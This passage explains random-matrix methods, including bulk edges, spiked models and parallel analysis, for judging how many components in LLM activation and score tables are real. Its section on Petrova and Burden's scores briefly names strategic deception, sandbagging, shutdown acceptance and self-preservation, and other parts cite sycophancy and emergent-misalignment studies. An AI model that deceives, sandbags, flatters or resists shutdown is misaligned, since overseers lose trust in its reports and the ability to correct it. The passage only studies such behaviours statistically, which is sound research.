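By the Tracy–Widom approximation, about 15% of noise samples with ten variables and 50 observations have an eigenvalue above the bulk edge of 2.09, so someone who treats every eigenvalue above the edge as a signal would be wrong that often on pure noise. The problem shrinks as the table grows, because the scale s falls quickly. With 1,000 variables and 5,000 observations, γ and the edge are unchanged but s is only 0.007, so the edge is nearly a sharp boundary.

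### Correlation matrices and a small real case

Probe readings usually go into a correlation matrix, which Johnstone's theorem does not directly cover. Dividing a column by its own sample standard deviation makes its entries depend on each other. As a workaround, Johnstone suggests scaling each column to length one and then multiplying it by a random length, drawn from the distribution of lengths for columns of independent normal numbers. If the original variables are normal and unrelated, the new table has exactly the distribution that the theorem assumes. Because the lengths are random, two people who analyse the same data will get slightly different answers.

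Ali (2026) reports in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that mathematicians have since proved that the largest eigenvalue of a noise correlation matrix converges to the same bulk edge. As far as Ali knows, however, the Tracy–Widom law has been proved only for normal entries or uncentred columns. Readings from real probes are centred and rarely normal, so for them the percentile is a well-supported approximation.

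A real data set with 37 variables and 24 observations is a useful test because it is small enough that a limit theorem could easily fail. Centring leaves 23 degrees of freedom, so γ is 37/23 = 1.61 and the edge is about 5.15. The Tracy–Widom 95th percentile is about 5.40, while simulated noise of the same shape has a 95th percentile of 5.34. As a threshold that noise should exceed 5% of the time, the edge is about 4% too low and the Tracy–Widom value about 1% too high. At this size, noise can easily give the first component 14% of the variance, five times the 2.7% that each variable contributes.

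Standardising the columns removes some of the accidental variation, so a small overestimate is to be expected. For the ten probes, the typical share and the 95th percentile will also be slightly below 19% and 22%. With so few variables, it is easy to avoid the overestimate by simulating the correlation matrix directly.

### When a real direction becomes visible

To find out how strong a signal must be, one can plant a signal of known strength in the noise. The spiked model does this with the true covariance matrix

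Σ = I + θuu′,

where I is the identity matrix, u is a direction of length one and θ is a positive number. Each observation is then ordinary noise with variance 1 in every direction, plus a random multiple of u with variance θ. The true variance along u is 1 + θ, and in every other direction it is 1. An eigenvalue that stands above the rest in this way is a spike.

Finding the largest sample eigenvalue λ takes four steps, which follow a derivation in Bandeira and colleagues.

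1. Let Z be the sample covariance matrix of the noise alone, with eigenvalues z₁, …, zₚ. The sample covariance matrix of the spiked data has the same eigenvalues as Z(I + θuu′).

2. Any such eigenvalue λ that is not also an eigenvalue of Z must satisfy Σ αᵢ²zᵢ/(λ − zᵢ) = 1/θ, where αᵢ is the component of u along the ith eigenvector of Z.

3. The eigenvectors of noise point in random directions, so each αᵢ² is close to 1/p. The left side becomes the average of z/(λ − z) over the Marchenko–Pastur curve.

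4. That average equals 1/√γ when λ is at the bulk edge, and it falls towards zero as λ increases. A solution above the edge therefore exists only if 1/θ is less than 1/√γ.

The condition is θ > √γ. When it holds, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to

λ = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

When θ is smaller than √γ, the largest eigenvalue converges to the bulk edge, as it would if there were no signal. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved this for complex-valued normal data in *Phase Transition of the Largest Eigenvalue for Nonnull Complex Sample Covariance Matrices* (2005) and conjectured that real data have the same threshold. Paul established the threshold for real normal data in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (2007) and found a matching transition in the eigenvectors. According to Bai and Yao's *Generalized spiked population model*, the data need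 not be normal. That paper states the condition for the whole population eigenvalue, 1 + θ > 1 + √γ.

The formula for λ is almost the same as Lawley's bias formula, which for a single spike gives (1 + θ)(1 + (p − 1)/(nθ)), with p − 1 in place of p. Random matrix theory adds the threshold below which the formula stops working, and this explains the shape of Sheena's table. With ten variables and 30 degrees of freedom, the threshold θ = 0.58 corresponds to a true first share of 15%. For a true share of 20%, which is above the threshold, the formula for λ predicts an average measured share of 25.3%, close to the simulated 25.0%. Lawley's formula gave an absurd answer for a true share of 12% because that share is below the threshold.

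Suppose that every pair of the ten probes in the running example has the same true correlation ρ. In units of the remaining noise, θ is 10ρ/(1 − ρ), which exceeds the threshold of √0.2 ≈ 0.45 once ρ is above 0.043. Many weak correlations can therefore produce a visible eigenvalue, even when each is too small to detect on its own with 50 prompts. Near the threshold, though, the spike is only slightly above the edge and will often be missed in a table this small.

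### A visible spike can point the wrong way

A sample eigenvalue above the edge shows that something departs from the noise model, but the eigenvector that comes with it may be a poor estimate of u. Its quality follows from the formula for λ. Suppose that the true variance along u, which is 1 + θ, grows by a small percentage, so that all the data stretch slightly along u. The sample eigenvalue then grows by that percentage multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between the sample direction and u, because only that fraction of the sample direction lies along u. Differentiating λ with respect to 1 + θ gives 1 − γ/θ², and so

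cos² = (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ).

This agrees with Johnstone and Lu's limit, which *A Guide for Sparse PCA* reproduces. The θ² in the denominator's fraction in Bandeira and colleagues' preprint is a misprint. At or below the threshold, the squared cosine is zero, and the estimated direction contains no information about the true one.

Suppose a researcher records a layer's 4,096 units on 200 prompts, and the signal's variance along a real direction u is ten times the noise variance in any single direction (θ = 10). Then γ is 20.5 and the threshold is 4.5, well below θ. The sample eigenvalue is about 33.5, above both the bulk edge of 30.5 and the 99th percentile for noise, about 31, so the researcher would usually detect the spike. But the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is only 0.26. They are about 59 degrees apart, and nearly three-quarters of the estimated direction's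 squared length is noise.

The next table shows the same direction with other numbers of prompts. The true eigenvalue is 11 in every row.

| Prompts | Bulk edge | Sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 101.0 | 101.1 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 30.5 | 33.5 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 14.9 | 20.0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 0.68 |
| 4,096 | 4.0 | 12.1 | 0.90 |

Detecting that a direction exists takes far fewer prompts than estimating where it points. In principle, 41 prompts are enough to put the spike above the edge, but reaching a squared cosine of 0.9 between the estimated and true directions takes as many prompts as there are units. A researcher who uses the first principal component of 200 activation vectors as a concept vector could have good evidence that a shared direction exists and still be working mostly with noise. If a second researcher repeated this with 200 new prompts,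 the cosine between the two vectors would be only about 0.26, because the noise in the two estimates is unrelated.

The error is much smaller when there are few variables. For ten probes with a common correlation of 0.3 and 50 prompts, θ is 4.3 and the squared cosine is about 0.95. The eigenvectors of small probe matrices are trustworthy whenever the first eigenvalue is well above the edge, but those of raw activations need separate checking. In *PCA in High Dimensions*, Johnstone and Paul list the inconsistency of sample eigenvectors and the upward bias of sample eigenvalues as the most notable effects of high dimension. Inconsistency means that the estimate does not converge to the true direction as the sample grows if the number of variables grows in proportion.

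### Correcting a measured eigenvalue

The formula for the sample eigenvalue also works in reverse. Multiplying out λ = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ) gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its larger solution is

θ = [λ − 1 − γ + √((λ − 1 − γ)² − 4γ)]/2.

For λ = 33.5 and γ = 20.5, this gives θ = 10, and so a true eigenvalue of 11. If λ is below the bulk edge, the estimate of θ is zero.

The formula assumes a noise variance of 1, but the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix must sum to p, so a spike lowers the noise variance to p/(p + θ). Suppose the first of ten probe components explains 25% of the variance over 50 prompts. Its eigenvalue is 2.5, or 2.5(10 + θ)/10 in units of the noise variance. Setting this equal to (1 + θ)(1 + 0.2/θ) gives θ = 1.56, which corresponds to a true share of the variance of 22%.

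Sheena's simulations can test the correction because their true shares are known. The correction changes an average measured share of 41.9% to 39.2% (the true share is 40%) and 25.0% to 19.5% (the true share is 20%). The measured 21.6% corresponds to an eigenvalue below the edge, so the correction returns 10%, which is the true share. However, these measured shares are averages over 10,000 samples. In a single sample with a true share of 20%, the eigenvalue can easily fall below the edge, and the correction would then wrongly return 10%.

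The same adjustment matters for the second component. Among ten probes with a common correlation of 0.3, the noise variance is 0.7, so the edge for the remaining eigenvalues is 0.7 × 2.09 = 1.47. A researcher who compares the second eigenvalue with 2.09 would miss a real second direction with a sample eigenvalue of 1.8.

Correcting the eigenvalues does not correct the eigenvectors. Bandeira and colleagues note that the inversion is the best correction if the goal is to minimise the largest error in variance along any direction, but that other goals call for stronger shrinkage because the directions are wrong. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* cites earlier work for a similar point, that even an ideal correction of the eigenvalues has to use the sample's noisy directions. Improving those directions requires prior information about where the true direction lies.

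### The bulk edge on language models

Several papers from 2026 apply these results to language models. They differ in how much their conclusions depend on the noise model and in whether they check it.

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) uses the edge as a cutoff for compressing networks. The method collects a layer's activations on a small calibration set, estimates the noise variance by matching the spectrum to the Marchenko–Pastur curve, and projects the layer onto the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie above the edge. It then trains the smaller network to imitate the larger one and repeats the process on the next layer. The method removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, an early language model, and the model's average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8%. A longer version of the thesis, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), describes the outlying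 eigenvalues as carrying causal information.

The compression results show that the retained directions are enough for the tasks after retraining, which is a weaker claim. Projecting onto the leading eigenvectors is ordinary PCA, and the law determines only how many to keep. Even that number depends on a setting, because the noise variance starts from a chosen quantile of the observed eigenvalues. Ettori tried several quantiles and found that values near the median gave the best balance of accuracy and size, whereas higher ones removed too much. That is a sensible way to tune a compression method, but it does not test whether the discarded directions are independent noise with equal variances. (Ettori also gives the detection threshold as θ > σ²(1 + √γ), which is the condition on the whole eigenvalue and not on θ.)

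The same work uses the law as a baseline for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. At each step of generation, the method stacks the activations of the last few dozen tokens, computes their spectrum, and records its entropy, the gaps between eigenvalues, and its distance from the Marchenko–Pastur curve. Hallucinated text had spectra closer to this curve. A small recurrent network computes a risk score from the history of these measurements. On questions from the HotPotQA data set, a hallucinated answer scored higher than a sound one 89% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 87% for the best of four other methods.

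The noise model does not have to be true here, because the classifier only needs measurements that differ between the two kinds of text. Thirty tokens from a layer with 4,096 units give γ ≈ 137, and at that ratio the model predicts that the largest nonzero eigenvalue is only 1.4 times the smallest. Consecutive tokens of a coherent text are far from independent, so the model is clearly false for this data. Every window should depart from the noise curve, and the detector measures by how much. The experiment provoked hallucinations by replacing half of the questions with ones that the accompanying text could not answer, so the detector could partly be picking up the mismatch between question and text.

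Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, give the law a smaller role. They study how three language models represent quantities such as digits and carries in two-digit addition and multiplication. For each quantity, they find the directions along which the average activation changes with its value, using randomly shuffled labels to decide how many directions to keep. They then check whether the remaining activations resemble noise by comparing their largest eigenvalue with the Marchenko–Pastur noise level, but they do not discard results that fail this check. That caution is appropriate, because the activations outside the directions for one digit still contain the other digits and the carries. An eigenvalue above the noise level is therefore expected and does not indicate that the researchers missed part of the quantity they were studying.

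Ali tests the assumptions most thoroughly. The data are tables of ones and zeros that record whether a model answered each question correctly on each of up to 100 passes through a benchmark. If a model's answers are independent draws, its questions should be uncorrelated across passes. No theorem guarantees that the Tracy–Widom law holds for these tables, because their entries are binary, centred and unequal in their pass rates. So for each run, Ali simulated 1,000 tables of independent answers with the same pass rates. At this size, the simulations can differ noticeably from the law. For one model with 43 questions, the largest eigenvalue was 2.56, against an edge of 2.74. That is roughly the 36th percentile for noise under the Tracy–Widom law, but the 60th in the simulations.

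In all twelve runs with independent draws, no eigenvalue passed the edge. When every question in a pass shared the same random seed, four eigenvalues passed the edge of 2.69, and the largest reached 10.0. Eigenvalues also exceeded the edge and every simulation in two runs where all the questions in a pass shared the same worked examples in the prompt.

Ali also measured how often the test misses weak influences, and the spiked model accounts for the results. When an influence gave every pair of questions a correlation of about 0.025, the test missed it in about half of the simulations with 43 questions but in none with 173. If an influence affects k questions equally, θ is about k − 1 times the correlation. This gives 1.05 for 43 questions, not far above the threshold of 0.66, and 4.3 for 173 questions, far above the threshold of 1.3. An influence on only nine questions, with a correlation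 of about 0.1, has θ ≈ 0.8, which is below the threshold for 173 questions. The test found such an influence among 173 questions in 11 to 12% of simulations, hardly more than its 8.3% false alarm rate on pure noise.

### What an eigenvalue above the edge rules out

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes that the data's entries are independent and have equal variances. An eigenvalue far above the law's upper edge is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it does not show which. A real shared direction would produce such an eigenvalue, but so could dependent prompts or a few units with very large variance.

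Johnstone's own example has this ambiguity. The data were 162 recordings of a speech sound, each described by 256 measurements. Three eigenvalues were obviously large. For the fourth, Johnstone estimated the noise variance from the remaining eigenvalues and found a 99th percentile of 1,768 under pure noise, while the observed value was 3,447. The same argument applied down to the twelfth eigenvalue. Johnstone concluded that the data really do depart from equal variances, not that speech has twelve components. About 50 men made the 162 recordings, so the recordings were not independent, and differences between speakers could account for some of the excess.

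The choice of null model can also change how many eigenvalues count as signal. When Ali compared 24 language models on the same questions, independence was not a reasonable baseline, because a strong model gets more questions right than a weak one. Under the strictest scoring, the table had 391 questions, and the edge for independent data was 25.4. Ali then simulated models that differed only in a single overall skill, and the median second eigenvalue was 28.2. Counting eigenvalues above the edge would therefore have suggested a second skill in data generated from one. The extra eigenvalue arises because answers are only right or wrong, which makes questions of similar difficulty correlate more strongly than others.

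An eigenvalue that exceeds what a better null model predicts still needs interpreting. With the answer options in their original order, the second eigenvalue in Ali's data was 49.9, more than a single skill plus random guessing could explain. When Ali rotated the options so that correct answers moved to new letters, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions, so it was not evidence of a shared gap in the models' knowledge. Much of it came from one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time.

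Papers that apply the edge to other matrices inside language models disagree about how much it shows. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which analyses the changes that further training makes to a model's weights, argues that any singular value above the edge must reflect signal. That follows if the changes are a simple signal plus independent, equal-variance noise, and if the matrix is large enough for the limit to hold. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) treats the split as a diagnostic proxy and does not assume that everything below the edge is noise. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026), which studies a training algorithm's updates, also says that the edge does not separate signal from noise exactly. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) compares the spectrum of a table of word embeddings with a generalised law that allows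 unequal variances, and finds a close match apart from a few outliers. Unequal variances alone do not explain those outliers, so they are better evidence of structure than outliers from the basic law would be.

A direction that passes the edge can still explain little of the variance. In the example with 200 prompts and 4,096 units, the detectable spike is real but explains only about 0.8% of the variance in the sample and 0.3% of the true variance. A direction that matters can also stay hidden. In the same table, any direction with θ below 4.5 can't be distinguished from the bulk, even if its variance is five times that of the surrounding noise. Bonner Lab's *Dealing with noisy data* (2023), a neuroscience tutorial, explains that signal need not have high variance and noise need not have low variance. The tutorial analyses brain scans of a person who saw 700 images twice, keeping only the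 covariance that recurred between the two viewings. The spectrum seemed to flatten out after about ten dimensions, but on a logarithmic scale it kept declining smoothly, with repeatable responses to the images far beyond the tenth dimension.

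## Permutation tests for the number of components

The Tracy–Widom percentile describes normally distributed noise, but real probe readings and test scores may be skewed, bounded or full of ties. A permutation test instead generates noise from the data by shuffling each column independently. This keeps the values in each column but breaks the pairing between columns, so any remaining correlation is due to chance.

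Parallel analysis is the usual form of this test. For a table with n rows and p columns, it works as follows.

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix and sort them in descending order.
2. Shuffle the entries of each column separately. Every column keeps its mean, variance and distribution, but each row now mixes values from different observations.
3. Compute and sort the eigenvalues of the shuffled table.
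4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000.
5. For each rank, take the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues. The largest observed eigenvalue has the largest shuffled ones as its yardstick, the second has the second ones, and so on.
6. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds its percentile, then test the second, and stop at the first failure.

The psychologist John Horn proposed the idea in 1965, using simulated tables of independent normal numbers instead of shuffled data. Buja and Eyuboglu introduced the permutation version in 1992. Researchers use Horn's name for both, and the two give similar thresholds unless the columns contain outliers or many ties. Horn compared each eigenvalue with its average in the simulations. On pure noise, the first component passes this test nearly half the time, so most researchers now use the 95th percentile instead of the average.

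The method has a good practical record. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2019) cites simulations by Zwick and Velicer in which the method was consistently accurate, and a comparison of 20 methods by Peres-Neto and colleagues in which it and its variants performed best.

### Why "keep eigenvalues above 1" keeps too many

In 1960 Henry Kaiser proposed keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since such a component explains more variance than a single standardised variable. With unlimited data, no component of unrelated variables would pass. But with ten unrelated probes and 50 prompts, 45% of the noise eigenvalues exceed 1 by the Marchenko–Pastur curve, so the rule typically keeps four or five noise components. More prompts hardly help, because nearly half of the noise eigenvalues still exceed 1 with 1,000 prompts.

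*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) provides a real example. It treats language models like people taking an intelligence test, so each row of its table is a model and each column is a benchmark. The mathematics is the same as for prompts and probes. For nine models on six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which the rule would keep. In 10,000 column permutations, the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue was 1.92, and 65% of the permutations gave a second eigenvalue above 1.49.

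A small difference in scaling can also change the rule's result. For three early models on four benchmarks, Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.24 and counts it as above 1, while warning that three models are too few to test. The eigenvalues sum to about 6 instead of 4, apparently because the calculation standardises with n and then divides by n − 1. On the usual scale, the second eigenvalue is 0.83.

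### When shuffling leaves only noise

Dobriban supplied the theory that parallel analysis had lacked. Write the data as X = S + N, where S is a signal made of a few factors and N is noise. Shuffling the columns acts on each part separately, giving a shuffled signal plus shuffled noise. The method works if two conditions hold:

- Shuffling does not change the distribution of the noise.
- The shuffled signal is small compared with the noise.

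The largest singular value of the shuffled table is then close to that of the noise alone, and a factor passes if its own singular value is larger.

The second condition is the less obvious one, because shuffling does not remove any of the signal's variance. A single factor gives every row a score and every column a loading, so all its variance lies in one direction. Shuffling keeps every squared entry but breaks the common pattern, and the same variance spreads over many directions. If the factor has singular value θ, the largest singular value after shuffling is about

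θ(1/√n + 1/√p).

Squaring the bracket gives the share of variance at the bulk edge, as expected, because shuffling turns the factor into noise. With 200 prompts and 4,096 units, the largest singular value falls to 9% of θ. With ten probes and 50 prompts, it falls only to 46%, so a large part of the signal remains in the data the test treats as noise.

Dobriban proves that, in large tables, the method selects every factor clearly above the noise level and none clearly below it. The theorem gives no guarantee for factors close to that level. It requires that p not be small relative to n and that each factor load on more than a few variables. Shuffling does not remove a factor confined to one column, because reordering a column does not change its variance.

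### How a strong first factor hides weaker ones

The leftover signal raises the threshold for every later component. For the ten probes with a common correlation of 0.3, the noise in each probe after the first component has a variance of 0.7, but the shuffled columns still have a variance of 1. Weaker factors are therefore compared with noise that has 1.43 times the real noise variance.

Dobriban's rough rule is that the method misses a factor when its θ is less than (1/√n + 1/√p) times the sum of all the factors' θ values. This threshold is 9% of the sum for 200 prompts and 4,096 units, and 46% for ten probes and 50 prompts, although the rule comes from theory for large tables and is only a loose guide for the smaller one. Dobriban points out that the method misses only factors that are minor relative to the others, but that doesn't help much if a researcher wants to show that there is no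 second factor.

Matching by rank introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose the first factor is real but explains only a small share of the variance. The second observed eigenvalue is then the largest noise eigenvalue, but step 5 compares it with the second-largest eigenvalue in each shuffled table, so noise will pass the test more than 5% of the time.

Dobriban and the statistician Art Owen later proposed two remedies. Deflation subtracts the first component from the data once it has passed the test, recomputes the noise level from what remains, and tests the next component against that. The subtraction is imperfect because the estimated direction is itself noisy. The derandomised version replaces the shuffling with a calculation. In a large table, the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data depends only on the variances of the columns, and a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law gives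 its limit. The calculated result is reproducible, whereas a borderline component can pass with one set of random shuffles and fail with the next. For standardised columns the limit is the ordinary bulk edge, so in small tables noise passes more often than it would with a 95th-percentile threshold.

### The second component needs a null that contains the first

In some tables, the second component cannot pass the ordinary permutation test even if it is real. Krakauer's main analysis covers 19 models on five benchmarks. The first eigenvalue is 4.50 out of a total of 5, leaving 0.50 for the other four combined. The second eigenvalue therefore could not have reached the permutation threshold of 1.48, and the reported p-value of 1.0 follows from arithmetic. The same is true of six of the seven analyses in that paper. The exception is the table of nine models, where the first component leaves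 2.27 and the second accounts for two-thirds of that.

Shuffling all the columns simulates a world with no factors at all. Once the first component has passed, that world is no longer a live possibility, and the useful question is whether one factor plus noise would produce a second eigenvalue as large as the observed one. A suitable null model therefore keeps the first component:

1. Approximate the data by its first component alone.
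2. Add noise to this approximation, either by shuffling the residuals within each column or by simulating the measurement error.
3. Standardise the new table, recompute its eigenvalues and record the second one.
4. Repeat, and compare the observed second eigenvalue with the 95th percentile.

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a null of this kind. They had 12 language models play 50 computer-generated card games against each other and estimated each model's strength on each game. They standardised each model's strengths across games, treating models as variables (p = 12) and games as observations (n = 50). The first component explained 38% of the variance and the second explained 16%. Under a null with exactly one factor, the 95th percentile for the second component's share was 18%, so they kept one factor. Leaving out the weakest model, or the three models added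 later, did not change that decision. They note that a test on 50 games has limited power and could miss weaker patterns.

Their threshold for the first component's share, the 95th percentile under their null, was 33%. For independent normal entries in a table of this size, it would be just under 20%. They built the null from measurement error. They resampled the matches 300 times, re-estimated all the strengths each time, and subtracted the average, which left 300 tables of estimation error. They then added these errors to each model's mean strength.

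Two features of the design probably make such errors more correlated than independent noise. First, the strengths on each game are relative and sum to zero, so overestimating one model means underestimating others. Some models also met only one opponent on a game, so any error in that opponent's estimate carried over to theirs. In one game, two models each played only GPT-5.4 and broke even, so all three received the same estimate. Second, stakes differ between games, so a few high-stakes games with large errors can dominate the correlations.

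A share of 38% is still significant against 33%, since only about one null table in 300 reaches it, but the margin is modest, whereas against 20% it would look overwhelming. The factor's meaning is less certain. Stronger models gain and weaker ones lose on the same games, and higher stakes alone would stretch the differences this way. The null does not include this effect because it holds each model's true strength constant in chips.

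### First components in tables of model scores

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure and acceptance of shutdown. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5. The table compares their first component with those from the other papers, using each paper's own null.

| Study | Variables | Observations | First share | 95th percentile of null | Even split |
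|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 37 behaviours | 24 models | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | 5 benchmarks | 19 models | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Krakauer, six benchmarks | 6 benchmarks | 9 models | 62% | 49% | 17% |
| Shadarevian and colleagues | 12 models | 50 games | 38% | 33% | 8.3% |

With nine models and six benchmarks, the first component can explain nearly half of the variance even when the scores are unrelated. The 60% for behaviours is much stronger evidence than the 62% for the benchmarks.

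Petrova and Burden report an eigenvalue of 22.28 against a threshold of 5.34. They also cite the mean correlation between behaviours (0.54) and a high Cronbach's alpha (0.978) as converging evidence for a single factor. These three results largely overlap, because for 37 variables a mean correlation of 0.54 implies an alpha of about 0.98 and a first eigenvalue of at least 1 + 36 × 0.54 = 20.4.

It is less clear whether one factor is enough. The second component explains 7.8% of the variance, an eigenvalue of 2.9. This would exceed the bulk edge of about 2.1 expected if the variance left after the first component were noise spread evenly over the behaviours. But the remaining variance is uneven, because the first component accounts for 93% of the variance in strategic deception and only 5% of that in sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). This unevenness raises the edge, possibly to near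 2.9. Testing the second component against a null that includes the first factor could settle the question.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading (−0.11). Petrova and Burden suggest this may reflect a tension with general alignment. But with 24 models, a correlation must reach about 0.40 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the loading is compatible with no relation.

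Krakauer's title refers to a fall in the first component's share on five benchmarks, from 92% among seven models released up to March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. Both shares exceed their permutation thresholds of about 58%. But each test compares one group's share with what unrelated benchmarks would produce, so neither tests whether the two groups differ. With only seven models per group, the evidence for a decline is weak.

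### The number of factors depends on the number of rows

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry et al., 2026) used system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to push three base models towards particular traits, such as narcissism or cooperation, and measured how other traits changed. This gave 73 to 89 altered versions of each base model, all scored on 19 traits. Parallel analysis supported three factors for two of the base models and four for the third.

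With only the fine-tuned versions that aimed to increase a trait, 14 to 18 per base model, parallel analysis supported one or two factors. Sample size alone could produce that drop. For 19 unrelated traits, the bulk edge is about 2.1 with 89 rows and 4.5 with 16, so a factor's eigenvalue has to be more than twice as large to pass in the smaller table. The smaller table also contains only one method of changing the model, so its true structure may differ. Either way, parallel analysis counts the factors that are detectable at a given sample size, and there may be more.

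Comparing the three factors across base models gives better evidence for them. Hunter and colleagues matched each model's factors with the consensus of the other two, using the cosine between their loadings. Every match had a cosine of at least 0.92, while the 95th percentile after shuffling each trait's column was 0.58. But the base models shared trait definitions, training examples and a judge, so some of the agreement could come from these.

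A table with only two rows has one component after centring, so that component explains 100% of the variance. This happened in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, where Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 language models. Only two models answered every item on a questionnaire about coping with stress. As Plisiecki and colleagues say, the 100% does not establish a one-dimensional structure. Parallel analysis could not have helped, because any random table with two rows also gives 100%. Plisiecki and colleagues' procedure also always kept at least one component.

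Their main result does not depend on that questionnaire. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, and the first component of the resulting 50 by 45 table explained 47.1% of the variance, compared with a bulk edge of 8.5% for unrelated scores.

### Yes-or-no answers

Normal noise is a poor substitute for tables of right and wrong answers, especially when some answers are rare. Suppose 50 models answer ten questions, and each question is answered correctly by only one model. If the answers are independent, any two questions have a 1 in 50 chance of being solved by the same model, in which case their correlation is exactly 1. In nearly one table in twenty, the same model solves at least three of the ten questions, which makes the first eigenvalue at least 3. For normal data of the same size, the 99th percentile of the first eigenvalue is only 2.40.

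Column permutation handles this correctly because it preserves the number of right answers to each question. Ali's simulations of independent answers with the same pass rates serve the same purpose.

Neither method preserves the row totals, so the first component will usually pass just because some models are better than others. A test for structure beyond overall ability needs a null that keeps both the pass rate of each question and the total score of each model. One way to generate it is to find two models and two questions where each model got only one question right, and not the same one, and to swap the models' answers to both questions. Each swap preserves both sets of totals, and many thousands of swaps randomize the table. Ali's simulation of models that differ only in a single skill is an alternative with the same aim.

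### Rows from the same family

Column permutation assumes that the rows are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the noise within a column would not change its distribution. Rows from independent prompts satisfy this assumption. Dobriban shows that it still holds when the same random vector is added to every row, and centring removes that vector anyway. The assumption fails when some rows resemble each other more than the rest do.

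Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, and sometimes weights. Of the 24 models that Petrova and Burden tested, 21 came from six developers with three or four models each. The three Mistral models ranked in the bottom three, and the three Anthropic models were all in the top four.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 24 models were eight distinct models, each included three times, and that the 37 behaviours were unrelated. The correlation matrix would be the same as one computed from eight rows. Its seven nonzero eigenvalues would average 5.3, and the largest would typically be about 9. Shuffling the columns separates the copies, so the threshold would stay near 5.3, and the test would find a factor in almost every such table of noise.

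This objection does not overturn the result for the first eigenvalue, which is 22.28. Even if all the models from each developer were exact copies, leaving nine distinct rows, the noise edge would be roughly 10. The second eigenvalue has no such margin. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with one model per developer, though this makes the threshold much higher.

Release dates create another dependence, because newer models tend to score higher on everything. When Krakauer removed a linear time trend from each of the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The component still passed the permutation test easily, but the correction doesn't remove any similarity between models from the same developer.

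## Null models that fit activations

Models from one developer are not independent observations, and neither are prompts written from the same template. Activation noise also fills few dimensions, a handful of units can hold most of the variance, and each layer builds on the one before. Any of these can produce a large first component without the structure a researcher is looking for, so a fair null model keeps these features of the data and removes only the structure being tested.

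### Prompts that repeat each other

Suppose the 50 prompts in the running example are ten templates with five near-identical paraphrases each. As with duplicate models, the correlation matrix is then almost the same as it would be for ten prompts. Centring leaves nine degrees of freedom instead of 49, which raises the bulk edge from 21% of the variance to about 42%. With pure noise, the first component would typically explain a third of the variance. A researcher who compared this with 22%, the 95th percentile for 50 independent prompts, would mistake noise for a strong factor.

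Paraphrases are usually similar but not identical. Survey statisticians handle partial repetition with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this correction to safety benchmarks, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates. With five paraphrases per template, 50 prompts have an effective sample size of 10 if the paraphrases are identical (ρ = 1) and about 17 if ρ = 0.5.

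Correlation between rows can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini models, put the same 350 prompts to eight model variants under three conditions and collected 8,830 responses. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size was about 1,716. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating the rows as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. That study first computes each statistic within each cluster of prompts, then across clusters.

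The usual design effect applies to averages, but eigenvalues depend on squared correlations between columns. Suppose there are n prompts, with m per template, and two unrelated probes whose readings each have correlation ρ within a template. The squared sample correlation between the probes then averages [1 + (m − 1)ρ²]/n. Because ρ is squared, weak dependence affects a spectrum less than an average. With ρ = 0.5 and five prompts per template, the 50 prompts are equivalent to 25 independent prompts for a spectrum and about 17 for an average. With the figures from *The Granularity Gap*, the design effect would be about 1.7 for a spectrum, compared with 5.15 for an average.

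Even this second version is only approximate for the largest eigenvalue. Dependent noise has a spectrum of a different shape, as *Spectral Density of Sample Covariance Matrices of Colored Noise* (2008) shows for filtered signals, so no single value of n makes the Marchenko–Pastur curve fit the whole spectrum. For ten templates, five paraphrases and ρ = 0.5, the generalised law for correlated rows gives an upper edge of about 29% of the variance, whereas 25 independent prompts would give 27% and 17 would give 32%.

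A permutation test does not require knowing ρ. The researcher shuffles the ten templates separately for each probe, keeping each template's five readings together. This preserves the resemblance between paraphrases and breaks only the link between probes. If the templates have different numbers of paraphrases, the simplest alternative is to average the readings within each template and analyse the resulting ten rows.

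### Noise that fills only a few dimensions

Seven concept vectors have at most six components after centring, so each would explain 17% of the variance if it were split evenly. If the vectors were noise, independent in each of a layer's 4,096 units, the first component would explain about 18%, because random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Compared with this noise baseline, a first component that explains 35% looks like strong evidence of a main axis.

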